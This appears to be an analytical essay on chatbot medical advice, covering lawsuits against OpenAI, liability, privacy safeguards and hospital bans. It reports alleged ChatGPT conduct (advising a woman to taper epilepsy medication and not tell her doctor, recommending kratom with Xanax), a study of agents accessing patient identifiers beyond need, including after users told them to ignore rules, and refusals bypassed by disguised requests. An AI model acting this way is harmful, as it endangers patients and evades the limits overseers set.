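On 29 October 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policies to prohibit providing "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, said that the restriction was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy governs how people use ChatGPT, which still answers a patient who asks about a rash. An earlier version for developers had also required them to disclose the use of AI and its limitations to the person receiving the advice. The 2025 wording dropped this requirement, so a professional who reviews the answer can now comply with the policy without telling the client that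 AI was used.

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave several companies' models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. For questions, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for models from 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The study counted only statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, not recommendations to see a doctor.

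That decline isn't all bad. A specific instruction such as "go to the emergency department if you can't keep fluids down" is more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, and people stop noticing warnings that appear every time. But a company that defends itself by pointing to its terms is in a weaker position if the warning appears only on a page few people open.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

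In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he first asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, general questions about his digestive and prostate conditions, and later uploaded scans and laboratory results. In October 2024 ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.

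Winters alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had 8 to 10 more. ChatGPT described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous" hours before he nearly died on 13 July 2025, when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

The complaint argues that a small label on the product, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info", was not an adequate warning. This is one of its stronger points, because the label doesn't mention medicine or specify what kind of mistake to expect. Other points look weaker. For example, Winters relies partly on a California law against AI systems that imply they hold a health licence, but according to the complaint itself, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after his embolism.

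He wants money, a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and a pause for ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Refusing all such questions would prevent some bad advice, but it would also deny answers to people who have no doctor nearby and to people ChatGPT would have correctly told to go to hospital.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The article repeats a claim that this is the first known case over a general-purpose chatbot's medical advice, but Sam Nelson's parents had sued OpenAI two months earlier over drug advice that might also count as medical. Nelson, who was 19, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects) and the prescription drug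 Xanax. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing kratom and Xanax on the day he died.

The family of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in October 2026. Wan feared that her medication, lamotrigine, was affecting her memory and speech when she was about to lose her job. The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, later sped it up, described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and once advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026).

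More of this case can be checked outside the complaint. The New York Times examined the chat logs and found that Wan had asked about problems with reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors, but mostly did not. The medical examiner's finding doesn't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, because people with epilepsy can die this way even while taking their medication. Stopping it suddenly does raise the risk of seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that ChatGPT contributed to her death.

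These suits join a larger group. In February 2026 a California judge combined a number of earlier cases as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Many of them concern suicide or mental health crises rather than advice about physical illness. The National Law Review describes them as part of a growing number of lawsuits that apply traditional product liability law to language models. Three more followed in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for ChatGPT's medical advice.

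Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Winters would have to show that he would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had answered differently, and Wan's family would have to show that she would have kept taking the drug. The chat logs help their cases because they record each question and answer. A patient who misremembers a doctor's advice rarely has such a record. The logs may also help OpenAI where ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor and the user carried on regardless.

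### Whether a human in the loop settles responsibility

Hospitals, regulators and chatbot companies often say that AI is acceptable as long as there is "a human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This gives a harmed patient somebody to complain to, but the reviewer may not have been able to prevent the harm, and others may also owe compensation.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four, and on average the doctors missed about two-thirds of them. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. AB 3030 would not have required a disclaimer on real messages that doctors had read this way.

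If a hospital sends 1,000 AI-drafted messages a week, 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers miss two-thirds of those, about 13 messages with serious errors reach patients each week under a clinician's name. A complaint would go to the nurse who sent the message, even though the hospital saved time by using the drafts and the software company was paid for them.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for cases where the person nearest an accident takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. The comparison doesn't excuse a lawyer who files invented cases, because looking them up takes minutes. It applies much better to a nurse who has 20 seconds per message and can't see the patient's record. Automation bias makes careful review harder still, and even a careful nurse can't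 catch an allergy that isn't in the draft or on the screen.

Chatbot companies may argue that a doctor's review moves responsibility away from them. American drug makers have a similar defence, because they can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The comparison might work for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but it doesn't help against Winters, who had no doctor in the conversation. Even drug makers must tell doctors about specific risks, which requires much more than saying that the product can make mistakes.

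Courts can hold more than one party responsible for the same injury, so the employer and the chatbot provider may still be liable when a reviewer makes a mistake. A fair division would hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The clinician would answer for errors that a competent person could catch in the time available, the employer for how much time it allowed, and the provider for dangerous patterns that only it could see across millions of conversations. California has taken a small step in this direction with AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

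## Technical restrictions and what they stop

Employers can try to prevent these harms with technical restrictions. A hospital's IT department can block doctors from opening ChatGPT, remove patients' names from discharge letters before the text reaches a chatbot, or supply a model that runs on the hospital's own server. Chatbot providers can also build limits into their products. These restrictions act at different stages, so one that protects a patient's privacy may not stop the chatbot from giving a wrong dose.

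### Blocking chatbot websites

An employer can block a chatbot by having its network check each address a browser tries to open and refuse the connection if the address is on a blocklist. A doctor who tries to use the chatbot for a patient's letter gets an error page, and the letter stays in the hospital. The block works even if the doctor is careless, and it costs little if the employer already filters websites. It also stops harmless uses, such as asking what heart failure means without mentioning a patient.

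The list needs constant updating, and chatbots now appear inside search engines and office software that an employer can't easily block. A phone on a mobile connection bypasses the hospital's network. In January 2026 an executive of the drug company Amgen told a conference that every medical student he had worked with at UCLA had ChatGPT open on their phone, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

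Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that prohibition could lead people to use chatbots in secret. They imagine a specialist, stumped by a rare case, who types the details into a free chatbot on a personal phone. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a similar view among industry leaders, some of whom sell approved alternatives. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured well how many staff switch to their phones after a block and how many stop using chatbots. A block could push some staff onto their phones and still reduce chatbot use overall.

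### Scanning prompts

An employer can instead send every prompt through a gateway, a program that inspects the text before passing it on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that the payments company PayPal runs for more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. It checks who sent the request and which models they may use. Where the use requires it, the gateway then searches the prompt for personal and payment data, using pattern rules and a detection model on PayPal's own computers. It can block the prompt, delete the sensitive part, or replace that part with a placeholder and restore the original later. Staff never hold the provider's access key, which makes the gateway harder to bypass.

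If the data check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the prompt. That is the safe choice, but a fault in the scanner then stops people's work. The gateway added a median delay of only 4 milliseconds in a benchmark of its core functions, though scanning with a detection model would presumably take longer.

The scanner protects only the information it detects. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) measured how much sensitive information got past several methods, using invented prompts in which they had marked every sensitive detail. Some prompts contained ordinary personal details, such as names and addresses. Others identified someone only indirectly, for instance through a job title and a spouse's employer.

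| Method | Personal details that got out | Implied identities that got out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 81% | 100% |
| Pattern rules and name recognition | 15% | 95% |
| The same, then rewording by a local model | 14% | 94% |
| The same, but a local model answers simple prompts itself | 0.6% | 44% |

Pattern rules work for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but they missed every person's name. The last method does best mainly because the local model answered 94% of the prompts that contained personal details, so those prompts never left the local system. The researchers didn't measure how good its answers were.

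The figures for implied identities are probably too high. Agyemang and colleagues counted a leak if any run of four characters survived, and almost any rewording of a long phrase keeps one. Only 11% of these phrases survived whole under pattern rules and name recognition. But a phrase can lose a word or two and still identify someone, so the true figure is likely to be between 11% and the reported one.

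### Redacting clinical text

Redaction tools delete identifiers or replace them with labels or invented details. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* defines *recall* as the share of identifiers that a tool finds and *precision* as the share of its deletions that were identifiers. A tool with low recall exposes patients by leaving identifiers in the text, while one with low precision removes medical content.

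Several recent studies measured recall on clinical text. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a UK hospital group. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes about children with cancer in Texas, and *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used 1,381 varied notes from Stanford. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) combined fixed rules with models that ran on one workstation. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for Greek hospital notes that removes identifiers on an ordinary laptop before the text goes to an outside model.

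| Text | Tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UK hospital records | Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 95.0% |
| UK hospital records | GPT-4 | 92.4% |
| Texas children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| Texas children's cancer notes | Two purpose-built tools | 75.9% and 80.1% |
| Stanford notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90%, averaged across types of identifier |
| Stanford notes | A small model that runs locally | 81%, averaged the same way |
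| US nursing notes | Burkin's combination | 98.9% |
| US discharge summaries | Burkin's combination | 95.3% |
| Synthetic Greek discharge notes | Morpheus | 96.6% |

The texts and scoring rules differ, so the table isn't a ranking. For comparison, when two clinicians marked the same UK records, one found 98.6% of what the other had marked. Nearly all the names in those records belonged to staff (only 31 of 6,901 were patients'), so the UK results are weak evidence of how well the tools protect patients' names.

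Many of the identifiers that tools miss take local knowledge to recognise. In Texas the models overlooked "TCH", the abbreviation for Texas Children's Hospital, and the names of its buildings. When Palacios and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for such identifiers, its misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13. One tool in the UK test found 24% of phone numbers before the researchers trained it on the hospital's internal extensions and 99% afterwards. On the Stanford notes, no large model found more than 66% of place names. Recall can also fall when a tool moves to another hospital. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) reports recall of 88% on text from the tool's original setting and 77% on text from a second institution. Hospitals should therefore test a tool on their own letters before trusting a published figure.

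The published figures depend on human annotations, which can be incomplete. In the Texas test, the language models removed 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers.

Higher recall usually lowers precision. On the nursing notes, Burkin's most cautious setting found 98.9% of identifiers, but only about 54% of what it removed was an identifier. Another setting found 96.5% with a precision of 83%. Asking the language model to check its own findings worsened the results, because it rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

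Wrong deletions matter more when someone wants medical advice than when a researcher is collecting data. Morpheus altered 2.8% of the clinical terms it should have kept. Three-quarters of these were drug names or terms named after people, and the tool replaced them with invented names of people or places without marking the change. A doctor who asked a chatbot about that text might get advice that ignores one of the patient's drugs. Some small models in the UK test did worse, and one added an injury that the record didn't mention.

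### The chance that one identifier survives

A tool that catches 99% of identifiers will still miss at least one in many letters. If a letter contains 20 identifiers and the tool has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| Recall | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
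| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that missing one identifier doesn't change the tool's chance of missing another. But real errors often occur together. For example, a tool that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears in the letter.

With 99% recall and 20 identifiers per letter, the tool misses an average of 0.2 per letter, regardless of how the misses are distributed. If it missed all 20 in some letters and none in the rest, only 1% of letters would still contain identifiers, but those letters would contain all 20. If it never missed more than one per letter, 20% of letters would still contain one. The 18% figure is therefore close to the maximum share of letters affected.

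In the Greek test, the notes held about 16 identifiers each, so with 96.6% recall and independent errors, about 42% of notes should have kept at least one. The actual share was also 42% (210 of 500). The close match is partly luck, because the misses were far from random. Of the 271 identifiers that survived at least in part, 199 concerned the hospital, mostly its letterhead.

No patient's full name, date of birth or social security number remained in any note. About 10% of notes kept something linked to the patient, such as part of an address or the month of an earlier illness. A remaining identifier doesn't always reveal who the patient is, and a hospital's name may matter little when the hospital itself is sending the text. Morpheus also runs a separate scan before the text leaves. It flagged only two of the 271 remaining identifiers, both telephone numbers, because it looks for items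 with a recognisable format.

### Clinical details that identify a patient

Clinical details are more likely to identify a patient when a hospital sends several messages about the same person. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital whose local model could consult a stronger outside model about emergency patients. They had another model extract facts from the outgoing messages and counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the hospital's register matched those facts.

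In one version, the local model rewrote each message to protect privacy. The facts from a single visit narrowed the patient's identity to ten or fewer people in only 1% of cases. Linking each patient's visits raised the share to 8%. With a weaker local model, the shares were 42% for single visits and 91% for linked visits.

The researchers then trained the local model to weigh the help it would get against everything it had already revealed. After that, an attacker couldn't narrow any patient down to ten or fewer people, even with linked visits. The system averaged 59.2% accuracy on three tasks, such as predicting the diagnosis, compared with 62.3% for an outside model that saw the whole record. The loss of accuracy is small, if it holds up in real use. The attack requires both the messages and the hospital's register, which an ordinary chatbot provider presumably doesn't have. *Privacy in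 Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) nonetheless calls the protection from cleaning prompts "surface-level" and argues that it can't withstand a motivated adversary.

### Accounts with no retention

Under a no-retention agreement, the provider still receives the whole letter but keeps no copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Palacios and colleagues tested models on real pediatric notes through Amazon's Bedrock service, under a business associate agreement that ruled out both storage and training.

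An approved account can also replace personal ones. Boston Children's Hospital gives staff "Internal GPT", which reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. 24x7 reports that administrators, researchers and clinicians each make up about a third of its users.

The hospital has to trust the provider to delete the text, and terms can change, as they did when Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models for 30 days. A browser extension can still copy the letter on the doctor's computer. The agreement doesn't affect the quality of the answer. If the hospital keeps no copy either, nobody can later find out what the chatbot advised.

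### Models on the hospital's own computers

An open-weight model can run on the hospital's own server, so the letter needn't leave the building. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe how University Hospital Bonn did this with DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight graphics processors. Staff reach it from the hospital's internal network. A badly configured or compromised local program can still leak data, so firewall rules stop the software from contacting the internet, and a monitor shuts it down if a forbidden connection becomes possible.

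Bonn's management and its data protection, security and compliance officers approved the system for use with patient data that includes names. The data protection officer limited storage of staff chats to 30 days because the stored chats are themselves confidential records.

Keeping data in-house doesn't prevent wrong answers. In a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, three of the 16 who used the model to draft conclusions from scan findings reported at least one error that could have had adverse clinical consequences if left uncorrected. Nobody reported a critical error in translating reports or simplifying them for patients. These numbers exclude any errors the radiologists overlooked.

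Local models used to be much worse than hosted ones, but the gap has narrowed. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, report that Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam. The model has run on a single server inside Hokkaido University Hospital's closed network since September 2026. The hospital decides when to change the model, so a provider's update can't make it worse overnight. For narrow tasks, much less hardware may be enough. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) found that a small model on a consumer graphics card matched a leading hosted model at extracting information from radiology reports.

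The best closed models still outscore the best open-weight models on harder questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions, and the best closed model scored 0.372 while the best open-weight model scored 0.325. The closed model cost 5.5 times as much, however, and recommended contraindicated treatments more often.

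The savings depend on how much staff use the model. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) compares a $150,000 server with $900,000 a year in cloud fees at GPT-4o's prices. The comparison assumes 648,000 requests a day, or 15 a second for 12 hours. A hospital with a tenth of that traffic would pay about $90,000 a year in cloud fees, so the server would take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting electricity and the staff to run it. Bonn and Hokkaido also use twice as many graphics processors as the server in the estimate.

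### Answers from approved sources

A hospital can make a chatbot search a chosen collection, such as its own manuals and current guidelines, and answer from what it finds. This mainly reduces invented references and outdated advice.

How the software searches greatly affects its accuracy. Enda and colleagues asked their model 180 questions about hospital documents, billing rules and guidelines. Without the documents, it answered 10.7% correctly. With the ten best-matching passages from a single search, it answered 81.3% correctly. When it could search repeatedly, open documents and run calculations, it answered 97.2% correctly.

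Most of the difference came from questions that required filtering or counting, such as which entries in a long list meet a condition. The single search scored 16.7% on these questions, and the repeated search scored 87.8%. Ten passages can't show how many entries a whole list contains, but the model may give a number anyway. The developers wrote the questions, and staff will probably ask vaguer ones.

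A restricted chatbot also repeats any mistake in its sources, and it can still cite a real document that doesn't support the answer, as legal research tools have done. Someone has to keep the collection up to date, and at Hokkaido it already holds 7,954 files. The chatbot is also less useful for a rare disease that the collection doesn't cover.

### Refusals and warnings

Providers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that look for dangerous ones. These are the only measures here that still work when someone uses a personal account at home. They can stop a casual request for false vaccine claims, but in tests by Modi and colleagues, disguising the purpose of a request nearly always got round Gemini's refusals.

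Stricter refusals also turn away honest users, such as a nurse who asks about a lethal dose to avoid giving one. A hospital that runs its own model has to supply its own filters, because the filters on a company's hosted chatbot don't come with the model's files.

Warnings are easier to add than technical restrictions, but they rely on the reader to heed them, and even doctors trained to question AI output can accept wrong advice. A warning about a specific danger should be more useful than a general one, but only if it appears, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner often didn't.

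### Limits on the records an agent may open

An AI agent is a model that can take steps by itself, such as searching a patient's record, before it answers. A hospital can limit which records the agent opens. A doctor's ordinary permissions are often too broad for this, because they may include access to a patient's address when the question is only about kidney function.

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents open only the data they need. The researchers gave five models synthetic patient records and clinical questions that could be answered without names or addresses. A separate tool provided these identifiers, which were made-up values that the researchers could search for in the models' answers.

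Three of the five models opened identifiers that they didn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 almost never did unless its instructions urged it to gather everything. Often the identifiers didn't appear in the answer, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had opened them. The extra access didn't clearly improve the answers.

A hospital that checks only an agent's answers can't tell what the agent has opened. If the model runs on another company's servers, any identifiers the agent read have already left the hospital by the time the answer arrives, even if they don't appear in it.

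Stricter written instructions reduced unnecessary access to identifiers but didn't end it. Under the strictest policy, it happened only when the user told the model to ignore the rules or claimed to have approval. A separate check before each access nearly eliminated it in the one model the researchers tested this way. The check used the same rule the researchers had used to decide which questions needed identifiers, so a real hospital with less clear-cut requests should expect more mistakes.

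Limits can also block necessary access. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped about 15% of the identifier lookups that its tasks required. Limits are also hard to apply to real clinical notes, because names often appear in the same sentence as the medical facts, and an agent can't open one without the other.

### Audit logs

A log records who used a tool, when, and perhaps what they sent. It doesn't block misuse as it happens, although staff may be more careful if they know it exists. PayPal's gateway is designed to write one record per request, linked to the person or program that made it. For agents, Lee and colleagues recommend recording each access together with the task it was for, so that an auditor can spot, for example, an agent that looked up an address while answering a question about kidneys.

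The hospital has to decide how much to record. In the Victorian child-protection case, a log of full prompts would have shown what the worker typed, but it would have created another store of confidential family details. Staff may also object to surveillance. Bonn's works council, which represents employees, agreed to the hospital's model on condition that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. Somebody also has to read the logs, which takes time that many small practices don't have.

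### What technology can't reach

The employer's measures work only if the letter passes through a system the employer controls. A doctor can avoid all of them by photographing the letter with a personal phone and uploading the picture to a consumer account. A hospital can make this less tempting by offering an approved tool that is just as quick, but it can't prevent it. It also has no control over patients who upload the letter at home.

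Technical restrictions can't make a tired reader question a convincing answer. They also can't settle whether to tell a patient that a chatbot was used, or who should pay when its advice causes harm, though a log may help establish what happened.

| Measure | Confidential data leaving | False answers and invented citations | Uncritical reliance | Deliberate misuse | Works on staff's own phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
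| Blocking websites | Yes, on the work network | Only by preventing use | Only by preventing use | Little | No |
| Scanning prompts | Partly | No | No | Little | No |
| Redaction | Partly | No, and it can add errors | No | No | No |
| Account with no retention | Stored copies only | No | No | No | No |
| Open-weight model on own computers | Yes, if properly isolated | No | No | No | No |
| Approved sources | No | Partly | No | No | No |
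| Refusals and warnings | Little | Little | Little | Partly | Yes |
| Limits on agents | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Audit logs | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | No | Only afterwards | No |

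## Bans, professional rules and laws

On 8 May 2023, staff at five public hospitals in Perth, Western Australia, received an email headed "Restrictions on the use of ChatGPT". Their employer, the South Metropolitan Health Service, had found that a doctor had used a chatbot to write a patient's discharge summary. It ordered staff to stop using AI tools for work that involved patients or sensitive information about the health service, though they could presumably still use them for other work. In The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved*, the service's chief executive, Paul Forden, said the doctor had entered nothing that identified the patient, and called the order a precaution.

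Forden's email gave confidentiality and security as the reasons. Accuracy mattered too, because the next doctor might have relied on the chatbot's notes, which had gone into the patient record system (Calafiore, 2023, *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation*).

### What employers forbid

WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) now covers the same hospitals and every other public health service in Western Australia. Staff may use only AI systems that their employer has assessed and approved, including for work on private devices. For clinical work, WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) also requires that a clinical governance body approve the system, and that its developer designed it for that purpose and trained it on data representative of the state's population. General-purpose chatbots don't meet this standard because they weren't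 designed for clinical work, and few products of any kind could easily prove that their training data represent the state's population.

Enforcement looks weaker than the rules. Each health service reports its own compliance and breaches once a year, but it can't report what staff do on phones it doesn't monitor. The health department can also carry out its own audits.

After a child-protection worker used ChatGPT for a court report, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) ordered the worker's department to take six steps, including blocking ChatGPT for child-protection staff. Other Victorian public bodies have more freedom. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) recommends that they limit the information they enter into public tools. The difference seems reasonable, since few other officials write reports that help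 a court decide whether a child is safe at home.

In November 2024, South Australia barred all its health staff from using generative AI until it had evaluated the risks, AusDoc reported in *State health department bans doctors from using generative AI such as ChatGPT*.

Other employers restrict chatbots by task. NSW Health (2024) lets managers ask a public chatbot for team event ideas but prohibits using ChatGPT for any clinical purpose. Dana-Farber, a cancer hospital in Boston, allows its private chatbot in administration and research but not in direct patient care. New Zealand's public health service told staff in September 2023 not to use generative AI tools for clinical decisions, patient advice or documentation (McBeth, 2023, *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*). In its newer guidance, the ban on entering patient information applies only to unapproved tools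 (Digital Watch, *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*).

Rules that restrict specific tasks still allow harmless uses, but a conversation can drift from one task to another. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analysed 30,503 chats in a tool that a hospital had approved for staff who don't treat patients. Most of the use was for emails and documents, but some prompts called for clinical judgement. The researchers think these prompts probably came from the few clinicians who used the tool even though the hospital had given them other tools.

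### Whether staff comply

Many employees break their employers' rules on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out with the consultancy KPMG. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% of the employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Breaking a policy could mean using a forbidden program or putting the wrong document into a permitted one, so the 44% doesn't show how many employees defied bans.

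In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, two in three office professionals said they had used AI at work although they knew company policy didn't allow it, TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* reported. The survey also found that 53% had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to stop.

In healthcare, workplace AI policies aren't clearly associated with less AI use. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and July 2026. Of these, 65% had used generative AI for work in the past year, and 47% knew of a workplace policy on AI in patient care. Nurses who weren't sure whether a policy existed had about 38% lower odds of using AI than those who said there was none. Uncertainty may make people cautious, or people who don't use AI may never have looked for a policy. Carter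 didn't ask what the policies said, and some of this use was surely allowed. Also, 129 nurses gave inconsistent answers, reporting no work-related use in the past year but saying elsewhere that they used AI for clinical tasks at least sometimes.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews that help explain why people disobey bans. The participants were blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Three used it anyway on personal laptops. One described having to choose between using it secretly and working more slowly than colleagues. The study is small and concerns software, but it suggests that a ban may take away an aid that a disabled employee relies on to keep up, which a hospital's IT department could easily overlook.

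None of this evidence shows how many people would have used chatbots without the ban. An employer could find out by banning chatbots in some departments before others and comparing anonymous surveys from each. No hospital seems to have published such a comparison.

### Whether an approved tool replaces the others

Providence, an American group of 52 hospitals, built its own chatbot for 120,000 staff because its chief information officer expected people to use ChatGPT anyway, according to *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT* in Becker's Hospital Review. The plan depends on staff switching once they have a safe alternative.

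*Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* reports that 2,149 of about 15,800 employees at Boston Children's Hospital asked for access to the hospital's chatbot, InternalGPT, in its first 14 months. About a third of them never logged in, and only 1,134, or 7% of all staff, used it. Most of those who never started or soon stopped cited a lack of time or trouble using or accessing the tool. The hospital added new models several months after their public release, and it capped monthly use, which made some people anxious about running out. Some of those who stopped said they had another AI platform.

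The study didn't measure unapproved use, so the 93% who never used InternalGPT may have used ChatGPT on their phones or no chatbot at all. Its data end in January 2025. Regular users who answered a survey estimated that the tool made them 30% more productive, but only 92 of 461 replied, and enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply.

Staff can keep using unapproved tools even when they have an approved one. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs but only 22% relied solely on tools their employer provided. IBM sponsored the study and sells such tools. The best argument for an approved chatbot is that it gives staff a lawful way to do the work, even if some of them keep using unapproved chatbots on their phones.

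### Professional bodies

An employer's ban applies only to its own staff, but doctors and lawyers are still bound by professional duties in solo practice. Professional bodies have mostly applied existing duties to chatbots and forbidden little.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance under which doctors should be able to give a rationale for following an AI system's recommendation and should document why they depart from one. This could create extra paperwork for a doctor who consults a chatbot and rejects bad advice, but not for one who never consulted it. Australia's health practitioner regulator holds practitioners responsible for their care whatever tool they use, and expects them to understand a tool's limits and tell patients about its use when appropriate.

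For American lawyers, the main national statement is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own rules, but most states base theirs on the association's model. It interprets several existing duties:

- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do. How closely they must check an answer depends on the tool and the task.
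- **Confidentiality.** Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, lawyers need the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- **Communication.** They must disclose their use of AI if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case.
- **Fees.** A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes on prompting may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

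The rule on fees makes lawyers less tempted to hide their use of a chatbot. It also means that a lawyer paid by the hour earns less by working faster, so clients may benefit more from fixed fees.

In 2023, soon after the fake citations in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges then issued their own orders. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected. They had a good point, since lawyers already vouch for every filing they sign. A certificate may remind a careless lawyer to check, but a lawyer willing to sign a brief without reading the cases it cites could also sign the certificate without checking them.

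Canada's Federal Court asks for a declaration when a document contains AI-generated text. Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has forbidden the use of generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, because these should contain the witness's own knowledge. The English police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement would have broken such a rule even if the statement had been accurate.

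### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy is the best-known case of a democratic government acting against ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI itself then withdrew ChatGPT from Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order did not require internet providers to block the site.

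In April the Garante said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions by the end of the month (Garante's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave EU residents a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and ChatGPT returned, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis for it, and had no system for checking users' ages.

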